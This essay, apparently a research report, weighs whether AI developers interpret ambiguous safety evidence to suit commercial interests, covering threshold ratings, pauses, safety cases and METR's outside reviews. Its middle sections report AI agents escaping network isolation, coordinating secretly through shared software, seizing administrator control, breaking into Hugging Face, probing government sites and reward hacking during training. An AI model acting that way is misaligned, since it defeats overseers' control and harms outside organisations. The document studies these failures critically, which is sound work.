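An innocent explanation for the timing is that OpenAI spent August testing the model and announced the result when it had one. The timing is also consistent with OpenAI accepting the Critical rating only once it had a way to release the model. An outsider would need to know when the decisive evidence arrived to tell which explanation is right. Either way, by rating the model Critical, OpenAI limited what it could sell and invited questions from governments when the breach had already drawn attention to the company.

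### The decisions side by side

| Decision | Reading chosen | Reason given | Cost of the alarming reading | Were the safeguards ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, known weapons (May 2025) | Alarming | Could not rule it out | Filters and stronger security, at a "reasonable" price | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent, known weapons (July 2025) | Alarming | Precaution | Monitoring and blocked answers | Yes |
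| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research (February 2026) | Reassuring | Staff survey | A report that Anthropic wrote anyway | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, next biology threshold (February 2026) | Reassuring | Too many mistakes in experts' protocols | Probably the release itself | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, hacking (February 2026) | Alarming | Could not rule it out | False alarms and identity checks for customers | Yes |
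| GPT-5.3-Codex, long-range autonomy (February 2026) | Reassuring | Substitute tests and staff judgement | Probably limits on internal use | No |
| Claude Mythos 5, novel weapons (June 2026) | Reassuring | Help fell short of the threshold | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, hacking (August to September 2026) | Alarming | Could not rule it out, then judged it crossed | Some paused work and limits on access | Yes, by the time of the rating |

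Developers chose the alarming reading of the evidence in four of the eight decisions, so they don't simply pick whichever reading is convenient. But in all four, the company could still release the model. In the two cases where the safeguards required by the alarming reading clearly weren't ready, the company chose the reassuring reading.

This pattern is suggestive, but eight cases are very few. Excluding Mythos 5, where the cost is unclear, three of the remaining seven decisions were reassuring. If readiness had nothing to do with the choice, there would still be a one in seven chance (3/7 × 2/6) that both unready cases were among those three. The numbers would also change if OpenAI's judgement about the six prompts were counted as a separate decision, or if Astra's timing were measured from 7 August.

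The way the cases became public also affects the pattern. Developers publish system cards for models they release. If a developer decides a model is too dangerous to launch, it may not publish a system card, and outsiders may never hear about the decision. A list drawn from system cards will therefore show developers taking precautions and releasing their models, even if they often withhold models out of caution. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became known largely because a newspaper reported it.

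Readiness may also reflect foresight. A company that sees a danger coming will start on safeguards early and tend to finish them at about the time the danger arrives. OpenAI spent months on its safeguards against hacking before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In that case, the company was ready because it had expected to reach the threshold, and the rating didn't depend on the safeguards being ready.

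The best evidence for pressure at the expensive thresholds comes from Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky. Gallagher reports that he said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His account of the pressure is valuable because it is awkward for a company to admit. His view of the decisions is weaker evidence, since people in the experiments on biased judgement also failed to notice how far their role had shifted their conclusions.

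OpenAI and Anthropic publish more than most developers, so the table may make the industry look better than it is. Gallagher describes two cases in which other developers narrowed the scope of a rule. In August 2025 xAI committed not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026 Google released an improved version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the model it was supposedly based on. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", but the company at first said the older ones still applied. It later said it had done additional safety evaluations.

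These cases come from a critic of the companies, and each developer had an argument for what it did. But xAI's case is especially useful because the evidence was clear. The model scored 71.9% against a limit of 50%, so xAI could release it only by reinterpreting the rule, and clearer tests would not have prevented that.

### Weak tests as the rival explanation

Poor tests may explain most of the other cases. Anthropic blames them for its "zone of ambiguity", and OpenAI says that even excellent results on all three of its hacking tests would not prove that a model deserves the High rating. When tests can't settle a question, people have to use judgement, and they will sometimes be wrong even when they are honest.

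In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that both faults are present. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligent AI would probably be a disaster, and reviewed five developers' frameworks as they stood in early 2025. They call it a dangerous mistake to treat a test score as the most a model can do, and the mistake favours the developer. They think competitive pressure encourages this, because an honest estimate of the total risk would frighten investors and governments.

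Weak tests can explain why a decision is difficult, but they don't explain why caution should be more common when it is cheap. Ordinary good sense might. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of being over a threshold, and that releasing it without safeguards would cost society 10 units if it is. The expected harm is 2 units. If the safeguards would prevent all of it, they are worth having at a cost of 1 unit, but not at a cost of 5. A perfectly fair-minded company would therefore be cautious in the cheap case and not in the expensive one. (The company would also have to count harm to society as if it were its own, and it has less reason to do that.)

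The chance of danger is still 20% in both cases, though, so an honest company would report that figure both times. A company engaged in motivated reasoning would describe the evidence differently depending on the cost, saying that it couldn't rule out danger when safeguards were cheap and that the model was below the threshold when they were expensive. OpenAI's two judgements about GPT-5.3-Codex look like this. Anthropic's judgements about Opus 4 and about the next biology threshold for Opus 4.6 do too, but less clearly, because the evidence for Opus 4.6 was better.

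Developers could make this visible by giving probabilities, which none of the five frameworks reviewed by Collman and colleagues provides for. For example, if Anthropic had asked its sixteen employees for a percentage, it could have reported the average and compared it with the next model's. METR recommended something similar. It would help even more if evaluators gave their figures before anyone told them what a high one would require. If their estimates dropped after they found out, the drop could not be due to the tests.

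If weak tests are the whole problem, developers' changes of method should make models look safer about as often as they make them look more dangerous. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic made its virology threshold harder to reach. It also surveyed a broader group of staff, who reported smaller gains from the model than the heavy users it had asked previously. It had decent reasons for both changes, but both made it easier to reach a reassuring conclusion. On the other hand, Anthropic counts the best score from any version of a model that it tested during training, and OpenAI counts a refusal to answer a dangerous question as a correct answer. Those choices make a model look more dangerous than it otherwise would.

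Anthropic also warned that comparing each model with the last can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which small steps hide the crossing of a threshold, the same process Vaughan described at NASA. On a set of biology questions that stand in for dangerous creative work, biologists with doctorates scored 14%, Opus 4.5 scored 52% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Anthropic declined to use this test to rule out danger.

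More cases would also make bias easier to detect. Suppose unbiased developers choose the cheaper reading of ambiguous evidence half the time, and biased ones three-quarters of the time. With thirty cases, an observer who inferred bias from at least twenty cheaper readings would wrongly accuse unbiased developers about 5% of the time and catch biased ones about 89% of the time. With eight cases and a threshold of six, those rates would worsen to 14% and 68%.

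One half is a guess, however, because nobody knows how often a judge with nothing at stake would choose the reading that is less burdensome for the developer. METR's review of Opus 4.6 is the closest example of such a judgment, but it covers only one of the eight decisions and arrived more than two months after the launch. To replace the guess, developers would have to give the evidence from each close call to people outside the company and record the outsiders' verdict before announcing their own.

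## Whether developers act on warnings when it costs them

Most borderline decisions about thresholds concern a finished model, and the company can take days or weeks to make them. When a warning comes during training or testing, someone has to decide quickly whether to stop the work. OpenAI had several such warnings in the two months before its agents (models that carry out long series of actions by themselves) broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. How OpenAI's staff responded to them is the AI industry's closest parallel to the record of O-ring damage before the Challenger disaster.

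### What OpenAI knew before the breach

The main source is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. In May the company was training several research models that it did not plan to release, and it intended many of the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. On 8 May an agent whose task depended on files it couldn't reach tried to get onto the internet and failed. Four days later another agent left a note in shared software, asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the software as a message board.

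By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was, how the team interpreted what it saw, or whom it told.

The next known warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that agents were using the shared software as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

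A week later, heavy use by the agents crashed the software. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI opened a security incident, took the software offline, fixed the weakness it had found, warned the supplier and built a fresh copy. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

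In effect, staff treated the events of late June as part of a test and those of early July as a breach of one piece of software. Neither label addressed why the agents kept trying to get out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the company did not yet understand what the events meant for containing its models or keeping them aligned. The leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the message board, although other staff had identified it eight days earlier.

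METR can't confirm this account. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week. Their investigation didn't cover the training incidents in May or OpenAI's response, so the account of what staff knew and decided depends on OpenAI's word. The account is fairly damaging to OpenAI, which makes it more credible, but a company investigating itself may still prefer to describe a bad decision as a failure to understand.

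### How well normalization of deviance fits

Some of this history fits Vaughan's theory of normalization of deviance. OpenAI had a clear rule for these agents: no internet access and no contact. An investigator can therefore measure how far practice moved from the rule, which is unusual in AI. Agents broke it in May. In late June, staff saw a more serious violation and let the test continue. OpenAI resumed cyber tests within two days of the discovery on 5 July.

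But nothing OpenAI has published shows that the on-call staff felt reassured on 27 June because the events of May had done no harm. The staff may never have heard of those events. At NASA, many of the same people saw damaged rings flight after flight and wrote down why each was acceptable, whereas at OpenAI different people seem to have seen different warnings, and nobody put them together until after the breach. OpenAI's case is closer to what Vaughan called structural secrecy. There was also little time for a habit to form, since only about two months passed between the first note and the attack.

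Normalization better explains OpenAI's attitude to cheating. Models in training often find ways to earn a reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI describes this as a long-standing problem, present in all current leading models, and says it has patched the vast majority of the tricks it has seen. NASA similarly treated falling foam as a maintenance matter. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model behind most of the attack, it found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more as training went on, and that the training had sometimes rewarded this.

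The safety test also helped create the danger, as NASA's air check did when it blew holes in the putty, though both organizations had legitimate reasons for testing. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with some safeguards switched off so that it could measure the models' full ability. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and the people who built the test had said that some might be impossible. Agents rarely gave up on those 198, which made up 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board.

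Money is a poor explanation for the decision on 27 June. OpenAI did not plan to sell the model behind most of the attack, and stopping one test would presumably have cost far less than delaying a launch. In the close calls about thresholds, developers tended to be careful when caution cost them little, but here the staff carried on despite the low cost of stopping. If commercial pressure played a part, it was probably indirect, through a general habit of keeping work moving.

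Suppose stopping would have delayed testing by one day, and the breach later delayed OpenAI's training by two weeks. Stopping was worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 14 chance (about 7%) of preventing the breach. The real break-even point was lower, because delaying one test by a day does less harm than delaying the training of a leading model by a day, and the breach also harmed other companies.

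On the same day, OpenAI published two slightly different assessments of its own conduct. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying post, it changed "could" to "should", admitting a mistake.

OpenAI also now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, doubt was treated as a reason to carry on. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which checks the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

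Whether developers act on a warning depends largely on how many false alarms the monitoring produces. If only one alert in fifty is real, someone who dismisses every alert will be right 98% of the time, and half an hour is enough to think of a plausible reason for dismissing one. The engineers who came to accept O-ring erosion on the space shuttle had a formal launch constraint, but Mulloy waived it six times.

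### What the companies stopped, and for how long

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about activity inside its own systems, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. They linked the activity to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and announced the link on 21 July. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model that drove the attack.

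In August OpenAI went further and paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It also moved staff from other work to security and alignment. The delay to its next product was short, since OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

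OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety framework in the same month. The old framework clearly had gaps, and it is sensible to revise rules after an accident. But a company that does this while a new model is waiting for release also has an opportunity to make the rules easier to meet. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI closed the gaps or loosened the rules until they can compare the two versions.

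Anthropic and Meta admitted in the weeks after the attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April. At the end of August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

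OpenAI paused work again in late September. On 20 September it ended a training run after an agent in it contacted an outside chatbot that it wasn't supposed to reach. Within days OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites, and it paused all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use, with no end date. MK's *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), relaying a report in the Guardian, says OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about what its agents had done.

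At about the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what staff had authorised it to do. Shelving it may have been the most expensive decision of the year. By the end of November, OpenAI's sales were running about $12 billion a year below its forecast. People familiar with the figures mostly blamed GPT-6.2, but sales might have been higher if GPT-6.1 had gone on sale in October. If its absence explained the whole gap, the decision would have cost OpenAI about $2 billion in sales over two months.

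Anthropic paused releases of new frontier models at the end of November, about three weeks after telling investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. It completed its share sale between the announcement to investors and the pause. It could keep selling its existing models.

| What stopped | What came first | How long | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber tests, early July | A crash, then staff found that agents controlled shared software | About two days | Probably small |
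| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs and research model, from 19 July | An alarm about OpenAI's own systems, then the link to Hugging Face | More than a month | Unknown |
| OpenAI's training of models for release, August | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | "Significant", with no figure |
| Anthropic's external cyber tests and riskier training, August | Breaches of three organisations | Several weeks | Unknown |
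| Meta's Muse model | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | An agent contacted an outside chatbot, and others had probed government sites | No end date set | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests | Planned October release dropped | Perhaps as much as $2 billion over two months |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, November | Anthropic's finding about automated research | Unclear | Unknown |

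### Clear evidence or outside victims

One reading of these events is that developers stop when the evidence becomes clear. A less flattering reading is that they stop only after outsiders have been harmed or have found out. The two are hard to tell apart because a break-in at another company is also very clear evidence. To separate them, we would need a case where a developer had clear evidence that no outsider knew about.

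OpenAI was in that position on 5 July, and its response supports the less flattering reading. Its agents had taken over part of its infrastructure, so the isolation had clearly failed. OpenAI fixed the fault it had found and resumed testing within two days. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped some training for weeks and began rebuilding the research environment. In its defence, the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the message board, and the later evidence showed much more plainly what the agents could do.

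The events of 19 July suggest the opposite. OpenAI staff began shutting down the test because of their own alarm, a day before they knew of any link to Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigators then helped establish that link by finding Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected and contacting the company. OpenAI would probably have discovered what its agents had done even if Hugging Face had kept quiet, though not until a week after the attack ended. Nobody can know whether it would then have told the public.

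The best evidence that developers will stop before anyone is harmed is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release the following month but shelved because of its own tests. But OpenAI had unusual reasons to be careful at the time. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face incident and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. Another public failure would have hurt OpenAI more in September than in June. Anthropic's November pause may be a second example, if the company paused because of its finding about automated research.

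Listing the pauses in date order also makes the case against the companies look stronger than it is. Almost every large pause came after the Hugging Face breach, but some might have happened anyway, because the models were becoming more capable over the same months. Outsiders also rarely hear about pauses they had no reason to notice. For example, OpenAI withdrew its long-running model from staff after the model escaped a sandbox, and this became public only because the company wrote about it.

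The record does support the narrower claim that OpenAI responded to serious warnings with repairs before the breach and with pauses afterwards. At least one of those pauses followed internal evidence alone. If so, OpenAI changed what it counted as a reason to stop only once there was a victim outside the company. The change may not last, since NASA also tightened its procedures after losing Challenger and still lost Columbia seventeen years later.

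### Robinson's essay and OpenAI's answer

David Robinson thinks the problem is more fundamental than any procedure. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In October 2026 he resigned and wrote in an essay in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care that its technology requires.

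He mainly criticizes an attitude to safety that, in his words quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He argues that people who have succeeded through extreme confidence don't easily acquire the humility this work needs. He considers incidents such as the Hugging Face attack typical of the industry, given how fast and flexibly its people work.

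Robinson proposes that AI companies borrow from fields that already know how to handle dangerous technology, such as nuclear power and aviation, where several layers of protection and slow, careful planning stop one person's mistake from causing a catastrophe. Robinson also argues that before companies build much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models will behave safely when nobody is watching.

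The decision of 27 June supports the first proposal. The on-call staff's judgement was enough to keep the test running, and no other safeguard caught the error. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson also cites a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. But extra layers of protection help only if they fail for different reasons. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, several layers of review relied on the same assumption about how pilots would react.

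OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. The pauses in August and September show that OpenAI does pause. They don't resolve Robinson's doubt that optimistic people will recognise in time when they need to slow down, because both came after OpenAI's agents had already reached outside systems.

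Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI employee who accepted that last year's safety practices no longer prevent serious incidents, agreed with part of this. But he was describing safeguards that had fallen behind the models, while Robinson was describing a culture that would trust its safeguards too much however good they were. If Achiam is right, better safeguards should reduce serious incidents for a while. OpenAI strengthened its controls in August and had another escape on 20 September, which slightly supports Robinson's view. However, this is only one incident, and a company that watches its agents more closely will also detect more incidents.

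Robinson's account is better evidence about pace, which he saw across a dozen launches, than about whether anyone misread a particular result. Mint reports that another safety leader, Johannes Heidecke, who had defended OpenAI's testing times in 2025, had already left, and that the company had recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Whatever the reasons for these departures, losing people who remember earlier warnings is a particular risk for OpenAI because those warnings went to different teams.

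### Slowing down together, and whether alarm pays

Amodei proposed that developers slow down together, because a company that pauses alone is the only one that loses by it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these measures regardless of what other developers did. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds leading models, agreed with the idea of slowing down.

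This proposal also came after outsiders had suffered harm, about six weeks after Anthropic disclosed its own models' breaches. Anthropic filed to sell shares in October, and Amodei published the second part of the essay in November. Meanwhile, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. The second and third steps depend on other people, so Amodei isn't contradicting himself by waiting for them. But readers can't tell from the essays how much growth Anthropic would give up if its rivals accepted the proposal.

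Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejected the proposal as a "distraction". He said that labs should shut down if their experiments have become unsafe, and pointed out that companies already face civil and criminal liability for rogue agents. Liability is a coherent alternative, since a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, but it works less well when staff don't foresee the damage, as at OpenAI on 27 June. Huang also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because Nvidia supplies most of the chips that developers use to train their models.

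Sceptics can say the same of Amodei. A developer that calls its technology dangerous is also advertising how powerful it is, and strict rules can hurt cheaper rivals more than the developer itself. If new rules cost every developer $200 million a year, OpenAI would spend 0.4% of its annualized revenue of about $50 billion, while a rival with $1 billion in revenue would spend 20%. Developers that give their models away and compete on price might have to stop. On this view, commercial pressure can favour the alarming reading of ambiguous evidence as well as the reassuring one, and outsiders should discount both. MK also mentions critics who call predictions of human extinction unscientific because nobody can test them.

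The sceptics are right about the incentive, which is a good reason to be careful with essays, forecasts and lobbying. It explains much less about what companies do with their own models. A pause delays the company's own product and does nothing to a cheaper rival unless a government acts. A developer that only wanted favourable rules could warn about the industry in general and keep releasing models, so OpenAI did not need to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra to make that case. A company can also exaggerate the dangers of AI in public while its staff play down a particular warning in private, so evidence of public exaggeration is no reassurance that staff take such warnings seriously.

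Which rules a company supports also matters. A rule that cost every developer the same amount would protect the largest ones, but California's Senate Bill 53 puts its duties on large developers, and a shared limit on the pace of progress would restrict the fastest-moving companies most. The agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed with President Trump at the end of September is voluntary, leaves them to what Tom's Hardware calls "self-police", and imposes nothing on rivals that did not sign.

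## Whether outside review can correct the reading

A company that polices itself chooses its tests, interprets the results and decides how much risk is acceptable. If commercial pressure distorts those choices, the company could limit its own discretion by committing to a rule before it sees the results, or outsiders could check its reasoning.

### Fixing the rule before the test

A developer's staff know from the start which answer suits the company, but they can write down what each result will mean before they run a test. This limits how they can interpret the result and how much evidence they can demand before stopping a release, though it doesn't address tests that nobody runs.

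Anthropic began with tests specified in advance, but in October 2024 it replaced them with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a fixed safety margin, because the science of testing was too immature to establish how large the margin should be.

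Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests for AI research in February 2026, but METR agreed with Anthropic that the model was not close to automating research. A rule that treated those passes as decisive would have raised a false alarm, although Anthropic would then have had to explain publicly why it was overriding its own rule.

A fixed limit also gives developers a target. After xAI released a coding model that broke its 50% limit on lying, it released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% on the same test, according to Gallagher. That score may be sound, but small differences around a limit mean little. On a test with 500 questions, a model with a true lying rate of 52% has about a 20% chance of scoring 50% or less. A developer that tested five versions with that same rate would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8^5). The rule therefore has to limit the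 number of attempts as well as the score.

Rules written in words leave even more room for interpretation. On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Cotra works at METR, but she was writing for herself and had not seen the confidential evidence. Within four days, Anthropic said that the company met the threshold but that its newest released model did not. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But a rule that allows both gives its author a lot of freedom, and Anthropic admits that this one "has proven difficult to operationalize".

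A reasonable compromise would let developers change their rules only before they see the results and only with the consent of someone who gains nothing from the release. Anthropic took expert advice before it made its virology warning harder to trigger, but under this arrangement an outside expert would have had to agree to the change.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

Developers could also accept the burden of proving that their systems are safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Readers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. This mainly raises the standard of evidence, because doubt now counts against a release.

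Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s. Before then, companies showed that a product was safe by following set design rules, and critics said this didn't make them think about the safety of the whole system.

Buhl and colleagues sketch what a safety case for an AI model might look like. The developer first states an objective, such as the model having less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. It might then argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm, and give test results for each dangerous ability. It also states what the argument covers, perhaps allowing for a year of improvements in how people use the model, after which it must write a new case. The developer also has to explain why a model below its safety framework's thresholds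 is safe enough, not just show that it followed the framework.

To be 95% confident of a risk that low from experience alone, a developer would need about 30 million years of use without such an event. The developer must therefore rely almost entirely on argument, which gives a company that wants to release plenty of room to persuade itself.

Outside review failed to correct the safety case that BAE Systems prepared for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, soon after BAE prepared it, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had written the safety case to confirm that assumption. When BAE handed over its work, it had left about 40%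 of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read BAE's reports.

Neither the written argument nor the independent adviser helped, because nobody involved seriously considered that the aircraft might be dangerous. Haddon-Cave still thought that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to remind authors what they were looking for.

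Buhl and colleagues, who advocate safety cases for AI, acknowledge critics' concern that safety cases give false assurance. They report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Their main protection is an independent reviewer who examines the argument before it reaches decision-makers. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that reviewers also consider an opposing document, which argues that the system is too dangerous. This seems the better protection against another Nimrod, because it gives someone the job of finding the flaw. A similar exercise, listing the weaknesses in their own case, helped students in the lawsuit experiments.

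Neither protection helps if nobody can write a good safety case. Buhl and colleagues concede that researchers don't yet know how to assure the safety of much more dangerous future systems. A developer that took the burden of proof seriously would have to stop when it reached such systems. Anthropic recommends something close to this for the whole industry, but has itself promised to delay only in the limited circumstances set out in its policy on competitors.

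### Reviewers from outside

Outside reviewers can examine how a developer interprets its safety evidence, and Anthropic has written detailed rules for such review. Its risk reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months, explain why it thinks the risks of its models are acceptable. Reviewers must be experts in testing for dangerous abilities. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic says it will avoid teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

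Anthropic gives reviewers the report with almost nothing removed and expects to answer their follow-up questions. It asks them to say publicly whether the report has enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree and what would reduce the risk. They must also judge whether Anthropic was right to remove material from the public version. They may not reveal confidential information, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct.

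These are good rules, but Anthropic only has to follow them in narrow circumstances. A review is compulsory when a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its automated-research threshold, and when the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. The trust has been able to request a review since April 2026, but thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested one of the August report. Anthropic therefore appears to have agreed voluntarily to the reviews METR has published so far. Even the November announcement to investors may not make the next review compulsory, because Anthropic based the announcement on models it had not yet built.

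The timing is a bigger weakness, because reviewers comment on a decision that executives have already made. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before they send it to the board and the trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and may later require this. It also plans to hire an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed its policy, but that firm will look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

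### A review that disagreed

METR (2026) tested these arrangements when it reviewed the February 2026 report and concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research.

METR had another reason to doubt the survey of sixteen employees. Its own trials with programmers had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work. METR also found gaps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had assumed that AI would automate AI research before it automated other dangerous sciences. METR thought this likely but wanted Anthropic to argue for it. Anthropic had also concentrated on full automation, but progress could still become dangerously fast if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

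After its review found Anthropic's argument inadequate, METR expected Anthropic to make two small changes. Anthropic would state that one of the sixteen employees had never directly answered the crucial question, and it would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements the employees had been asked to imagine. By the time METR published, Opus 4.6 had been on sale for three months and Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

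METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, so there was no reason to withdraw the model. But METR relied on evidence that became available only after the launch. A strict safety-case approach would have required Anthropic to supply that evidence, or better arguments, before releasing the model.

METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises the first review, from October, as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

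| Section reviewed | METR's review | METR's objection | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | 8 May 2026 | The evidence was inadequate | Very low |
| Misalignment, August report | 20 October 2026 | Questions about the method | Low |
| Automated research, August report | 5 November 2026 | The July models may have crossed an early-warning threshold | Low |

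The November review came closest to changing an important judgement. Five days after METR published it, Anthropic told investors that it had met its automated-research threshold. METR may have influenced the decision, because it had been studying the company's internal data since August. But Anthropic had already told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, so it was probably heading towards that conclusion anyway. METR also took sixteen weeks to publish its verdict on the July models, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

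### Access, pay and redactions

Reviewers are less useful if they depend on the company they review. METR has largely dealt with the problem of pay. Donations fund METR, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and it accepts no payment for assessing risk. METR's *Updates* says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The experiments on auditors still give some reason for caution, because people paid a flat fee also sided with their client.

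METR still depends on companies for access to their models and data, and for the free tokens it needs for its research. A developer that disliked a review could choose not to invite METR back. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could veto publication. It did not use the veto or remove anything, and METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only confidential material. By November, Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so.

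So far, METR does not seem to have lost its access by criticizing Anthropic. It published objections to the company's reasoning in March, in a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk (METR, 2026), and again in May. Anthropic then gave it about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with staff.

However, all three reviews in the table accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, which may have been correct. Suppose an independent reviewer had a 90% chance of agreeing in each case, and a reviewer afraid of losing access would always agree. The chance of three agreements would then be 73% with the independent reviewer and 100% with the fearful one. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of reviewer equally likely should now put the chance of the fearful one at about 58%. The three agreements are therefore weak evidence about whether reviewers are independent, and the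 record will stay weak evidence until a reviewer faces a model it thinks is too dangerous.

Readers can't easily check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets, as he acknowledged.

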